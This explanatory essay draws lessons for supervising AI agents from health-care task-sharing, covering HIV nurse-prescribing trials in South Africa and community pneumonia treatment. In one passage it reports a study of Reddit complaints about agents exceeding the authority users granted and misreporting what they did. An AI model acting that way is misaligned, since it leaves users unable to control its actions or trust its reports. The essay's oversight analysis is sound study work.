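# Supervision and Escalation Rules for AI Agents: Evidence from Delegated Health Care

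## What task-sharing is and why it bears on AI agents

Task-sharing means giving work that highly trained clinicians normally do to people with shorter training. In some countries nurses prescribe HIV drugs, and in others villagers with two weeks of training treat children for pneumonia. Health systems have delegated work like this for decades, mostly because they lacked doctors, and researchers have tested many of the arrangements in trials. People who hand work to AI agents (AI systems that take actions over several steps toward a goal) must also decide what the agent may do alone, how to check its work, and when it must hand a case to a person.

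Task-sharing is a response to a large shortage of health workers. On its page *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes*, the World Health Organization (WHO) projects that the world will lack 11 million health workers in 2030. The projection made in 2016 was 18 million and the one made in 2022 was 10 million, so the long improvement has stalled. Some places have perhaps one psychiatrist for every 500,000 people, according to *Mental health interventions by lay counsellors* (Connolly, Vanchu-Orosco and colleagues, 2021).

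A patient there who does not see a less-trained worker will probably see nobody. In 13 of the 19 studies that Connolly and colleagues reviewed, the comparison group likewise sat on a waiting list or got no treatment. Such studies can show that lay counselling is better than no treatment, but not how it compares with seeing a psychiatrist. People who delegate to an AI agent could often have done the work themselves, so they usually need to know how the agent's work compares with their own.

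### Who the delegated workers are

The delegated worker is the less-trained person who takes on the task, though the term can also cover an AI agent. The delegator is the clinician, user or organisation that hands over the task and remains accountable for it.

Health workers who take on delegated tasks vary widely in training. In the nine African countries that *Skilled Birth Attendants* covers, doctors train for six to seven years and nurse-midwives for three to four and a half. Clinical officers diagnose and treat patients, and in some countries perform surgery, without a medical degree. Their training takes three years in Kenya and Tanzania but six in Zimbabwe, where only experienced nurses can enroll, so the job title is a poor guide to skill. *Bridging the human resource gap in surgical and anesthesia care* reports that clinical officers in Kenya and Uganda complete a one-year internship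 after their three-year diploma, and can qualify in a speciality such as anaesthesia with another 12 to 18 months of study.

Community health workers usually live in the area they serve. They visit homes, give health advice and increasingly treat common illnesses. *Community health workers at the dawn of a new era* (Schleiff, Aitken and colleagues, 2021) summarised their training in 29 national case studies. Training lasted five days for one group of volunteers in Ghana, about three months in Kenya, a year for Ethiopia's health extension workers and three years for their Nigerian counterparts. In programmes for treating sick children in the community, the median was two weeks, according to *Training, supervision and quality of care in selected integrated community case management*.

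Lay counsellors are members of the community who had no mental health training before they learned one or more specific treatments. In the trials that Connolly and colleagues reviewed, their courses lasted from two days to a year. Preparation can continue after the course. In one depression programme covered by *Effectiveness of lay workers delivering behavioural activation for people with depression*, workers took a three-week workshop, then spent six months as interns in primary care clinics, and had group supervision every week.

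### Shifting, sharing and presence

The WHO's 2008 guidelines, written with the American AIDS relief programme PEPFAR and the United Nations AIDS programme, defined task-shifting as "the rational redistribution of tasks among health workforce teams". Specific tasks move, where appropriate, from highly qualified workers to people with shorter training and fewer qualifications. Task-sharing came to mean a more collaborative arrangement, in which more kinds of worker learn to do a task and those who already do it can keep doing it.

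In *Task shifting and health system design* (2019), the European Commission's Expert Panel on effective ways of investing in Health found the WHO definition too narrow. The panel argued that a rational redistribution might also move tasks sideways or upwards, to patients, or to machines. Its examples included software that analyses heart rhythms or screens cervical smears. Health policy discussions therefore included giving clinicians' tasks to machines before anyone delegated work to AI agents.

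Das and Grant (2026) report in *Distinguishing task shifting from task sharing through the delegating provider's presence* that 66% of 2,072 publications used "task shifting", 24% used "task sharing", and many used both without distinguishing them. "Task-sharing" can refer to both wherever the difference does not matter.

The difference between sharing a task and handing it over matters when someone has to design supervision. Das and Grant studied 16 Indian health organisations and found that official descriptions often did not match the work. A large company in Mumbai had trained volunteer employees to complement its professional counsellors, which on paper was task-sharing. But staff feared the stigma of seeing a counsellor, so the volunteers became the main and often the only contact, and handled colleagues' distress with no professional involved. In a Gujarat hospital, managers hired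 a doctor of traditional medicine to handle routine emergency cases independently, but this doctor deferred to the consultant on every clinical decision.

They propose classifying the work by who takes part in the task as it happens, rather than by its design. The delegator counts as "functionally present" only when engaged in real-time, two-way clinical decisions, with the power to change the task while it is under way. The work is task-sharing if the delegator is present in this sense and task-shifting otherwise, no matter how good the backup is.

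At six nurse-led health centres in rural Rajasthan, nurses run consultations, acute care and maternity care themselves for 90,000 mainly tribal people. Doctors visit once a week and answer the phone when a nurse calls, but Das and Grant still class them as absent. A doctor on the phone can influence only the cases a nurse calls about, and a nurse who has unknowingly misjudged a case has no reason to call. An ambulance service in the same study also relied on remote doctors, but there the call-centre doctor was effectively present, confirming drugs and doses while the paramedic treated the patient and repeated the instructions back.

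The table lists the five arrangements that Das and Grant distinguish. They wrote only about health workers, and the last column extends their scheme to software.

| Arrangement | In health care | Delegator present? | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working together on site | A psychologist and a community health worker run a therapy session | Yes | A developer and a coding agent change a file together, turn by turn |
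| Live guidance from a distance | A call-centre doctor guides a paramedic | Yes | A user follows each step remotely and can redirect the agent |
| Help on request | A nurse can telephone a doctor | No | The agent can message a user who is busy elsewhere |
| Scheduled supervision | A doctor visits weekly | No | A manager reads the agent's log every Friday |
| Review afterwards | A supervisor checks old records | No | A developer reads changes that are already live |

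One common way of using AI agents fits this scheme badly. Suppose an agent drafts forty emails overnight and the user approves them at breakfast. That is prospective review: a person approves each decision before it takes effect. The user controls everything that goes out, yet took no part while the agent was working, and so would count as absent. A nurse with a sick child in the room can rarely hold a decision until morning. Software often can, so for agents the timing of the review deserves as much attention as presence. (Retrospective review is the alternative, where a person checks all decisions, or a sample, after they have taken effect.)

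The criterion is also untested, and nobody has yet shown that matching supervision to presence makes patients safer. Das and Grant call the criterion a hypothesis. They drew it from one country and had no independent observers repeat their classifications.

### Scope, supervision and escalation

Every delegation involves three choices, whether or not anyone writes them down.

Scope is the list of tasks and cases that the worker may handle without asking. A community health worker might be allowed to give rehydration salts to a two-year-old with diarrhoea, but not to treat a newborn with a fever. An email agent might be allowed to sort and draft messages, but not to send them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, makes a similar distinction: sending an external email or deleting a database is irreversible, so it needs tighter control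 than drafting an email. The law can also narrow scope after work has begun. In *An updated framework for task shifting and sharing* (Das, Grant and colleagues, 2026), a participant reports that public health nurses in the Indian state of Kerala had begun prescribing when pharmacy associations challenged the arrangement and a court stopped it, so patients had to go back to the primary health centres.

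Supervision means checking, correcting and supporting the work before, during or after it is done. A nurse might visit the community health worker each month, watch a consultation and go through the register. The email agent's user might read every draft, or let the agent send routine replies and read a tenth of them on Fridays. In both cases, the supervisor's attention is limited. Management scholars use the term "span of control" for the number of workers one manager can handle. Tomašev and colleagues want to know the equivalent for AI agents, or how many one expert can oversee without undue fatigue and with an acceptable error rate. They expect the answer to depend on the task.

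Escalation means handing a case to someone with more authority or skill, and for patients it is usually called referral. The community health worker sends a child who is convulsing or cannot drink to a clinic. When a message threatens a lawsuit, the email agent alerts the user and does not reply. A missed escalation is the error of keeping a case that should have been handed over, and an over-escalation is the error of handing over a case that the worker could have managed.

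Missed referrals trade off against unnecessary ones. Suppose a worker sees 1,000 cases, of which 50 need a doctor. The worker refers 90% of those 50 and, unnecessarily, 10% of the other 950. The doctor then receives 45 cases that needed referral and 95 that did not, while 5 that needed it are missed. A more cautious worker would miss fewer than 5 but send the doctor many more than 95 unnecessary cases. If the worker referred every case, delegation would save the doctor no work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, that requiring confirmation for every action can cancel the value of delegating.

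An escalation rule also needs a place to send the case. Das and colleagues first drew their planning framework for task-sharing as a continuous cycle. Health staff and other reviewers in India objected that it needed an "escape route", a way to refer a patient onward or hand the whole task back, and the 2026 version includes one.

### How researchers test delegation

Delegation has had both good and bad results, sometimes with workers who seem similar. The Expert Panel cites a study from six European countries in which replacing one qualified nurse with a nursing assistant for every 25 patients was associated with 21% higher odds of death. Dulisse and Cromwell (2010), as summarised in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026), found no evidence that deaths or complications increased after a rule requiring physicians to supervise nurse anaesthetists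 was removed. Neither result comes from a randomised trial. Hospitals that employ more assistants may differ in other ways that affect survival, and places that drop a supervision rule may be those where nurses were already working well alone. Stronger study designs can help separate the effect of delegation from such differences.

A non-inferiority trial tests whether one option is no worse than another by more than a margin set in advance. Suppose treatment fails in 10% of doctors' patients and the researchers choose a margin of 5 percentage points. If nurses' patients fail 1 point more often, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 points better to 4 points worse, the trial shows non-inferiority because the whole interval is within the margin. If the interval reached 7 points worse, the trial would not show it, even with the same estimate. The margin reflects a judgement about how much harm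 is acceptable, since 5 points allows up to one extra failure in every 20 patients. A poorly run trial can also make non-inferiority easier to show. If doctors end up treating many of the nurses' patients, the two groups will have similar results however skilled the nurses are.

In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly assign whole clinics or villages to one arrangement or the other. Randomising individual patients would often blur the comparison, because a nurse who has learned a new protocol may also use it with patients in the control group. Cluster trials need more patients, because patients at the same clinic resemble each other and each extra one adds less information than a patient from another clinic. With *m* patients per cluster and a correlation *ρ* between them, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For 50 patients per clinic and a correlation of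 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so 2,000 patients give about as much information as 1,000 randomised individually.

Before-and-after studies compare the same place before and after a change. They are cheap, and when a government changes a rule everywhere at once, they may be the only option. But their results also reflect everything else that changed in the meantime, such as a new drug or a milder malaria season. Adding a comparison area that kept its old rules helps, provided the two areas had similar trends before the change.

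Rare harms are hard to detect with any of these designs. If no one dies in a trial of 300 patients, the true death rate could still be about 1%.

### The argument for the comparison

A supervising doctor relies on a health worker who handles most cases well and some badly. The doctor often cannot tell in advance which cases will go badly and has no time to watch them all. Someone who delegates to an AI agent is in a similar position, and the argument for learning about AI agents from health workers starts from that similarity.

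Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had carried out delegated work. They sorted the complaints into 23 kinds of failure, including exceeding the authority a user had granted and misreporting what the agent had done. They then surveyed 73 experienced users, who considered the failures they rated most severe to be the hardest to notice as well. The survey collected opinions and did not measure detection rates, and the Reddit communities leaned heavily towards programmers. Supervising a clinic from its paperwork presents a similar problem, because when a worker mistakes a child's pneumonia for a cold, the register shows only a cold.

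If that is right, more checking of the same kind will not catch the worst errors, and a delegator has to rely more on scope and escalation. One Reddit user in the study complained that supervising the agent took several times longer than doing the job alone.

Other researchers have also compared oversight of AI with supervision of health workers. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* treats mandatory review of medical AI as a new form of the supervision rules that once bound nurse anaesthetists. In its model, providers' influence can keep such review above the level patients would choose. Supervision rules in health care may therefore reflect professional interests as well as safety. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) draws on the example of American nurse practitioners, who may practise independently, in collaboration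 with a physician or under continual direction.

Someone who delegates to an AI agent faces a problem similar to that of someone who delegates to a health worker, which is a reason to expect similar remedies to work. But software makes mistakes and learns differently from people, so only results from AI agents in use can confirm or refute this.

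## Nurses prescribing HIV drugs in South Africa

In 2004 the public health service in the Free State, a South African province of 2.8 million people, began offering antiretroviral treatment, a combination of drugs that suppresses HIV. Nurses assessed patients and prepared them for treatment, but only a doctor could write the first prescription, and a doctor had to review it every three to six months. Doctors were scarce, and these reviews took up much of their time. *Task shifting and integration of HIV care into primary care* (Uebel, Fairall and colleagues, 2011) reports that only 25% of the people in the province who newly needed treatment in 2007 started it that year.

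Many patients died while waiting for treatment. *Task shifting of antiretroviral treatment from doctors to primary-care nurses* (Fairall, Bachmann and colleagues, 2012) analysed clinic records from 2004 to 2007 and found that 29% of patients with a CD4 count of 350 or less had died within a year. The CD4 count measures immune cells per microlitre of blood and falls as HIV progresses. At the time, most adults qualified for treatment only when their count dropped below 200.

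Patients could therefore also die if only doctors prescribed the drugs. In 2005 provincial health managers asked researchers at the University of Cape Town to add HIV prescribing to a nurse-training programme the researchers had already piloted in the province. Many people doubted that nurses could prescribe these drugs safely, and national policy was unclear, so the province and the researchers agreed to test this in a randomised trial.

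### CIPRA-SA: nurses monitoring treatment

Nurses had a narrower job in CIPRA-SA, a separate South African trial. In *Nurse versus doctor management of HIV-infected patients receiving antiretroviral therapy*, Sanne, Orrell and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 812 patients at two primary care clinics to a nurse (404) or a doctor (408). A doctor had already started every patient on treatment, according to *Nurse management of ART matches doctor care in South African trial*, aidsmap's report from the conference where the researchers presented their results. The assigned nurse or doctor then saw the patient at weeks 2, 4, 8 and 12 and every 12 weeks after that.

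The researchers counted treatment as having failed if the patient died, dropped out, missed too many visits, or had a severe side effect that kept them off the drugs for more than 42 days. They also counted it as failed if the viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, did not fall enough or stayed above a set level in two consecutive tests. They set the non-inferiority margin at a hazard ratio of 1.40. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events happen in two groups, so the trial had to rule out a failure rate 40% higher with nurses.

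Treatment failed for 192 of the nurses' patients (48%) and 179 of the doctors' (44%). The hazard ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.33, so nurse monitoring was non-inferior. The result is still compatible with a failure rate a third higher among the nurses' patients. Side effects and drop-outs made up 72% of all failures. Whoever monitors a patient can only partly prevent these events, so a measure dominated by them will tend to make two groups look alike.

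Virological failure, a more direct measure of the treatment, occurred in 44 of the nurses' patients and 39 of the doctors'. Ten of the nurses' patients died, as did 11 of the doctors'. With so few deaths, the nurses' true death rate could have been from about 40% to about 200% of the doctors' rate.

The doctors in this trial were also beginners. They had recently qualified, and both groups took about two weeks of lectures on HIV treatment, according to Health-e News' *Nurses can also do ART* (2010). Pambazuka News' *South Africa* (2010) reported that the clinicians who trained them stayed on call throughout. CIPRA-SA therefore compared nurses with novice doctors when both could ask an expert. It does not show how either group would have compared with HIV specialists.

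Sicker patients, whether defined by a CD4 count under 200 or by a high viral load, did no worse with nurses than with doctors. But aidsmap reported that doctors recorded more cases of severe side effects that led to a change of dose or drug. Nurses may have missed some cases, or doctors may have changed drugs too readily, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

### STRETCH: from repeat prescriptions to first ones

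The Free State trial went further and let nurses prescribe, under a programme called STRETCH (Streamlining Tasks and Roles to Expand Treatment and Care for HIV). Fairall and colleagues randomly assigned the province's 31 nurse-led HIV treatment clinics to STRETCH (16 clinics) or usual care (15).

Nurses needed legal permission to prescribe the drugs. The province's medicines committee gave it on condition that they completed the training and worked at one of the 16 clinics, and 103 nurses registered.

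The extra training was at least four sessions of one to two hours, held at the clinic and built around example cases. It added to the standard training for nurses in both groups of clinics, which was a two-week course on HIV treatment, half of it practical, and six to eight sessions on a guideline for HIV and lung disease. The trainers were nurse managers, many of whom already supervised the clinics where they taught. Uebel and colleagues expected nurses to lose confidence if a patient they had started on treatment became seriously ill, so they also taught the trainers how to debrief the nurses.

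A written guideline set the limits of the nurses' scope. A nurse could not start treatment, and had to send the patient to a doctor, if the patient:

- had a CD4 count below 50 or stage 4 HIV disease (AIDS)
- had taken HIV drugs before
- was taking medicine for tuberculosis or another chronic illness
- was bedbound or pregnant

Nurses referred patients already on treatment if they had a falling CD4 count, a detectable viral load or a clinical problem. Only doctors could tailor the drug combination, change it or prescribe second-line drugs.

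A nurse can check almost all of these criteria against a test result or the patient's file, so one who misjudged how ill a patient was would often still make the referral. The criterion "clinical problem" is weaker because it depends on the nurse noticing the problem.

The criteria also had a drawback. About 17% of the untreated patients in the STRETCH clinics had a CD4 count below 50. They were among the patients most at risk from waiting, but the guideline sent them to doctors, and the shortage of doctors had caused the waiting.

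Nurses took on the work in stages. After the training they began writing repeat prescriptions for stable patients who had been on treatment for at least six months. Later they began starting new, uncomplicated patients. The order makes sense, because someone who has taken the same drugs for six months without trouble has shown that they tolerate them, and an undetectable viral load shows that the drugs work. A new patient has shown neither. (Utah's pilots of AI prescribing also involve renewals.)

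Staff at each clinic decided when to move on. All 16 clinics reached repeat prescriptions, but only six began first prescriptions in January 2008 as planned, and two never did because of problems with staffing and drug deliveries. Nurses had little trouble with repeat prescriptions, while many hesitated over first ones when they could refer the patient to a doctor instead. This fits the idea that nurses should take on the easier decision first, but does not prove it, because every STRETCH clinic used the same order.

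### How doctors stayed reachable

Doctors worked on site at only five of the 16 clinics. Nurses at the other 11 relied on doctors at distant hospitals, who were less able to help. The programme's coordinator, a family doctor with HIV experience, gave advice by telephone and visited each clinic about every four months in the first year, then less often. There was also a hotline to a specialist centre.

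These arrangements worked unevenly. Georgeu, Colvin and colleagues interviewed staff and patients during the trial for *Implementing nurse-initiated and managed antiretroviral treatment (NIMART) in South Africa* (2012). Some nurses said they were too intimidated to ring a specialist they had never met, and found it easier to ask the coordinator. Some clinics had no working telephone. The coordinator ended up doing far more than planned, including mediating between doctors and nurses who disagreed about treatment protocols.

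These nurses had many channels for getting support, but whether they used one depended on who would answer, so counting the channels would have overstated their support. An AI agent will not feel intimidated, so that obstacle may not carry over, but its escalation requests can also go unanswered.

At two clinics, patients died or developed complications soon after starting treatment, and nurse prescribing stopped for a time. One nurse and manager described feeling guilty and wondering whether the old way would have prevented the harm. Many patients this ill died whoever treated them, so staff at a single clinic could not tell from a few deaths whether the nurses were prescribing badly without comparing their results with those of similar clinics.

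### What happened to the patients

The clearest result concerns repeat prescriptions. Fairall and colleagues followed 6,231 adults who had already been on treatment for at least six months, 3,029 of them in STRETCH clinics and 3,202 in control clinics. They wanted to show that the share of patients with a suppressed viral load a year later would differ by less than 6 percentage points in either direction. The share was 71% in the STRETCH clinics and 70% in the control clinics, a difference of 1.1 points (95% confidence interval −2.4 to 4.6), which met the trial's criterion for equivalence. About one patient in six had no viral load result, and the researchers counted them as unsuppressed. Among patients with a result, about 84% in each group had suppressed the virus.

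The other half of the trial followed 9,252 adults with CD4 counts of 350 or less who had not yet started treatment. For this group, the researchers hoped for better results, not just equivalent ones, because fewer patients should die waiting if nurses could start treatment.

| Patients not yet on treatment | Deaths in STRETCH clinics | Deaths in control clinics | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
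|---|---|---|---|
| All | 997 of 5,390 | 747 of 3,862 | 0.94 (0.76–1.15) |
| CD4 count 201–350 | 102 of 1,351 | 90 of 907 | 0.73 (0.54–1.00) |
| CD4 count 200 or less | 895 of 4,039 | 657 of 2,955 | 1.00 (0.80–1.24) |

STRETCH did not measurably reduce deaths overall. The healthier patients seem to have benefited, but the evidence is weak. The researchers had planned to compare them with the sicker patients, but had not fixed the exact CD4 boundaries in advance. Chen and Alam (2019), in *STRETCHing HIV treatment*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed both main results. For the healthier patients, the reduction in deaths was statistically significant under one of their methods but not under another that gave a very similar estimate.

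Other parts of care improved. Nurses and doctors in STRETCH clinics diagnosed tuberculosis in 20% of the untreated patients, against 13% in control clinics, and more patients stayed in the programme (63% against 58%). But these patients also saw both nurses and doctors more often than control patients did, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra care, regardless of who provided it.

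The trial provides much less evidence on whether nurses can safely write first prescriptions. Nurses wrote only 965 of the 3,712 first prescriptions in the STRETCH clinics (26%), so they started treatment for just 18% of the patients enrolled there. If those patients were otherwise typical but had died at one and a half times the rate they would have under a doctor, the overall death rate would have risen by only about 9%, well within the trial's confidence interval. Fairall and colleagues concluded that nurses can start treatment safely, but NEJM Clinician judged that this "remains a question", which seems the better reading of the mortality result alone.

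Several things limited how many patients nurses started on the drugs. The province ran out of money for the drugs and suspended many new starts for three months. It also sent more doctors to the clinics during the trial. By the middle of the study, 73% of control clinics had a doctor on site to start treatment, compared with 44% of STRETCH clinics. The extra doctors may have hidden a real benefit of nurse prescribing, because the control clinics no longer had the doctor shortage that STRETCH was meant to relieve.

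### Why this task suited delegation

Most patients took one of two standard drug combinations, including 94% of those already on treatment in the STRETCH clinics. A nurse writing a repeat prescription therefore mostly had to decide whether to continue the standard treatment or refer the patient.

The viral load test then showed whether that treatment was working. A laboratory produces the result, so both the nurse and a supervisor can learn of a problem the nurse overlooked. A community health worker's register provides no such independent check.

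However, objective tests help only if someone does them. Among the patients who started treatment during the trial, 34% in STRETCH clinics and 43% in control clinics had no viral load result. A viral load test also cannot detect liver damage from the drugs or a missed case of tuberculosis.

There was usually time to correct a mistake, too. Stable patients collected their drugs every month, and CIPRA-SA required two high readings, after at least 24 weeks of treatment, before it counted a rebound as failure. Health-e News' *Good news for ART delivery in Africa* (2009) reported that another trial, of 3,321 adults in Uganda and Zimbabwe, suggested CD4 tests become useful in the second year of treatment for deciding when to switch drugs. A very ill patient who has not yet started treatment has much less time. One nurse told Georgeu and colleagues about a new patient who died at a clinic because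 she was too ill to take the 4 a.m. transport to the treatment site.

The same conditions would make a task safer to give to an AI agent. If an agent pays a company's regular invoices, the company can check the payments against the bank's statement, which does not depend on the agent noticing or admitting an error. The company can also usually recover a wrong payment if it finds the mistake soon enough. It has neither protection when an agent negotiates a contract, where mistakes may surface years later, when the other side relies on a bad clause.

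### Limits of the trials, and what came after

Both trials kept many difficult cases away from nurses. STRETCH did this through its guideline, and CIPRA-SA did it at enrolment by excluding people with, among other conditions, a newly diagnosed AIDS-defining infection, suspected hepatitis, nerve damage or a drinking problem likely to interfere with the study. It also required a clinical safety team to approve the next drugs if a patient's first ones failed, according to trials.co's *Evaluation of Two Anti-HIV Treatment Strategies in Resource-Limited South African Communities*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. The results therefore support nurses working within a defined scope while doctors take the rest, but they do not show that nurses can replace doctors in HIV care. STRETCH also followed patients for 18 months at most, which is too short to reveal slower harms in a treatment that people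 take for life.

In 2010, while the STRETCH trial was still finishing, South Africa's government allowed nurses across the country to start and manage treatment. *Treatment Outcomes and Costs of Providing Antiretroviral Therapy* later compared matched patients at one primary care clinic and one hospital clinic in Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg. After 12 months, 76.5% of the primary clinic's patients and 74.2% of the hospital's were alive and in care. The yearly cost for each such patient was $238 at the primary clinic and $428 at the hospital. Long, Brennan and colleagues (2011), in *Treatment Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Shifting Management of Stable ART Patients*, also found good results when a hospital moved stable patients to a nurse-run clinic. Neither study randomised patients.

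Nurses also became much more willing to start patients on treatment, at least in some places. Green's *Clinical Mentorship of Nurse-Initiated Antiretroviral Therapy (ART) in Khayelitsha, South Africa* reports that nurses in Khayelitsha, a township outside Cape Town, started 77% of eligible patients on treatment. Doctors there still took more of the patients with tuberculosis or advanced disease, and they saw or discussed 24% of the nurses' patients before treatment began.

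The national policy required nurses to begin putting patients on HIV drugs by a set date, whereas clinics in the STRETCH trial had moved at their own pace. *Clinical Mentorship of Nurse Initiated Antiretroviral Therapy in Khayelitsha, South Africa* lists a lack of mentors for newly trained nurses among the programme's problems. Fairall and colleagues had warned that nurse prescribing might work less well without the clinical and management support the trial clinics received, and the trial did not test the effect of permission to prescribe without that support.

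## Community workers treating childhood pneumonia: when home treatment beat referral

The South African nurses could check most of their referral criteria against a test result or the patient's file. A community health worker who sees a coughing child has a timer, a coloured strap to measure the child's arm, a few medicines and a list of signs to check. In integrated community case management (iCCM), workers use these to treat pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria in children aged two months to five years, and refer children who are too ill to stay at home. According to the WHO (2014), pneumonia killed over a million children under five in 2013, and only about a third of cases received proper antibiotic treatment.

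For years the WHO classed pneumonia as severe if a child's lower chest pulled inwards with each breath, and workers had to refer every child with this sign. Many families could not make the journey, so researchers tested whether workers could treat these children at home.

### One child with a cough

Suppose a mother brings in a two-year-old who has been coughing for three days. A worker who follows WHO's manual for the iCCM training course, *Caring for the sick child in the community* (2011), starts by asking about the cough and then about every other problem on a form, because the mother may mention only the one that worries her.

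Next, the worker looks for chest indrawing. The mother lifts the child's shirt, and the worker watches the lower ribs while the child is calm. A healthy chest moves out as the child breathes in. If the lower chest clearly pulls in instead, at every breath, the lungs have become stiff.

The worker then counts the child's breaths for a full minute. Fast breathing is 40 or more breaths at this age and 50 or more for a baby under 12 months. This child takes 46 breaths and so has pneumonia, whereas a ten-month-old with the same count would not. Finally, the worker checks whether the child is unusually sleepy, measures the arm and looks at the feet.

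A danger sign is any sign that obliges the worker to refer the child. The 2011 list was:

- a cough for 21 days, diarrhoea for 14 days or fever for 7 days
- blood in the stool
- convulsions
- being unable to drink or feed, or vomiting everything
- chest indrawing
- unusual sleepiness or unconsciousness
- severe malnutrition (a red reading on the arm strap, or swelling of both feet)

This child has no danger signs, so the worker gives the mother a five-day course of amoxicillin, an antibiotic, explains when she should bring the child back immediately, and arranges a follow-up visit. If the child had a danger sign, the worker would start treatment, write a referral note and help find transport.

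Anyone can repeat a breath count to check it, but identifying chest indrawing and sleepiness depends on what the worker notices. A worker who misjudges how ill a child is may therefore also miss the signs that call for referral.

### Three trials of treatment at home

Pakistan employs about 90,000 "lady health workers", women with at least eight years of schooling, three months of classroom training and a year of supervised fieldwork. Each serves about 1,000 people from her own home. In Haripur, a largely rural district in the north, Bari and colleagues randomly assigned 28 areas to one of two rules for children with chest indrawing but no more serious danger signs. In 14 areas, the workers treated the children at home with five days of amoxicillin. In the other 14, they gave one dose of another antibiotic, co-trimoxazole, and referred the child to a health facility, as official policy required.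 Soofi and colleagues ran a similar trial with 18 areas in Matiari, in the southern province of Sindh.

A third trial, *Innovative, enhanced community management of non-hypoxaemic chest-indrawing pneumonia* (2022), covered 208 areas in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India and Malawi. The workers who treated children at home also used a pulse oximeter, a clip-on device that measures blood oxygen, and referred any child with a reading below 90%.

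| Trial | Treatment failed, home | Treatment failed, referral | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Deaths, home and referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haripur | 165 of 1,857 (9%) | 241 of 1,354 (18%) | −8.9 (−12.4 to −5.4) | 1 and 2 |
| Matiari | 187 of 2,341 (8%) | 273 of 2,069 (13%) | −5.2 (−13.7 to 3.3) | 2 and 1 |
| Four countries | 90 of 2,081 (4.3%) | 79 of 1,816 (4.4%) | −0.01 (−1.5 to 1.5) | 5 and 5 |

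(The split of the Matiari deaths comes from a systematic review, *Treatment of Severe Community-Acquired Pneumonia with Oral Amoxicillin in Under-Five Children*.)

Home treatment halved the failure rate in Haripur. The Matiari trial also favoured home treatment, but its result is much less certain because it randomised so few areas. If the researchers had randomised the same number of children individually, the interval would have been about 2 points either side of the estimate instead of 8.5.

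Home treatment's advantage in Haripur may be partly due to the drugs. In an earlier study cited by the WHO (2014), treatment failed in 18% of children with chest indrawing who took amoxicillin and 33% of those who took co-trimoxazole. The referred children in Haripur took only one dose of co-trimoxazole before someone else took over their care, so the drug probably does not explain the whole gap. But the two groups differed in both the drug and the place of treatment, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

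Most families of the referred children sought care, but rarely the hospital care with injections that the policy was meant to provide. In *Household Costs for Treatment of Severe Pneumonia in Pakistan*, Sadruddin, Shehzad and colleagues traced 211 of these children. Private practitioners treated 131 of them and government facilities treated 53, while only six were admitted to hospital. Delay and uneven private treatment are therefore more likely causes of the extra failures than families staying home.

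The Haripur result also depends on how failure is defined. Most of the difference in failure rates came from children who still had a fever and chest indrawing on day 3. When researchers in the four-country trial applied their own definition, which ignored day 3, to the Haripur data, the failure rates became 5.8% and 8.6%, which was no longer a statistically significant difference. The Haripur assessors also knew how each child had been treated, unlike those in the later trial. Home treatment probably helped children in Haripur recover sooner, and there is little sign in any of the trials that it did worse than referral.

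Across the three trials, which included more than 11,000 children, eight died in each group. That is too few deaths to rule out that home treatment doubled the death rate or halved it.

Workers in Haripur could still refer a child after starting home treatment, because they saw each child again on days 2, 3, 6 and 14. Of the 212 home-treated children whom Sadruddin and colleagues followed, the workers later referred 14, none of whom needed hospital admission.

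### How the WHO changed the rules

In 2014 the WHO merged two of its categories of childhood pneumonia for clinics and other health facilities. Fast breathing and chest indrawing were both now classed as "pneumonia", which clinics could treat by prescribing amoxicillin to take at home. Children with a general danger sign, such as convulsions or being unable to drink, were classed as having "severe pneumonia" and still had to go to hospital for injections. Children with both HIV and chest indrawing also had to go to hospital.

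The change rested mainly on trials in which doctors diagnosed the children. In one, at seven sites in Pakistan, hospital care added little benefit. Treatment failed in 8.6% of children who received injections in hospital and 7.5% of those whom doctors sent home with amoxicillin.

The WHO did not extend the new rule to community workers. It knew of the Haripur and Matiari trials but wanted evidence from other regions before it let people with little formal education make the same decision. For the next ten years, a worker who followed the WHO's rules referred a child with chest indrawing to a clinic, where a nurse could prescribe amoxicillin and send the child home. Pakistan's government adopted outpatient treatment for these children in 2019 (Suhag, Khuwaja and colleagues, 2026, *Outpatient management of children with chest indrawing pneumonia in primary healthcare settings*).

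The four-country trial supplied the missing evidence. Thirteen years after the Haripur results, WHO's *Guideline on management of pneumonia and diarrhoea in children* (2024) suggests that community workers treat chest indrawing themselves if the child has no general danger sign. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the evidence for it as low-certainty. It applies only where a working programme trains community workers, gives them equipment and drugs, follows up with the children and monitors the results.

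### Deriving the escalation rule

A worker deciding whether to refer a child should not simply ask whether the clinic is better at treating pneumonia. The clinic can help only the children who reach it. Let *c* be referral completion, the share of referred patients who arrive. Let *a* be the failure rate among those who arrive and *n* the failure rate among those who never do. Referral as a whole then fails at the rate

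*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *n*

and treating locally is better whenever its own failure rate, *h*, is lower than this.

In an illustrative case, 60% of referred patients arrive, treatment fails in 5% of them, and 30% of those who never arrive do badly. Referral then fails in 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15% of cases. A community worker with a failure rate of 10% does better than referral, even though that rate is twice the clinic's. The two options do equally well when the share of patients who arrive is (*n* − *h*) / (*n* − *a*), where *n* is the failure rate among patients who never arrive, *h* is the rate for home treatment, and *a* is the rate among those who arrive. Here that share is 20/25, so referral is better only if more than 80% of patients arrive.

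The answer can differ for a sicker child in the same village. The numbers in this table are invented as well.

| | Treated locally | Referred and arrives | Referred, never arrives | Referral overall, 60% arriving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest indrawing only | 10% | 5% | 30% | 15% | Treat |
| General danger sign | 40% | 15% | 60% | 33% | Refer |

A low completion rate is therefore a reason to ask how much the higher level of care adds for each kind of case, not a reason to stop all referrals. A first dose before the journey can also reduce *n*, which is why workers give rectal artesunate to children with severe malaria.

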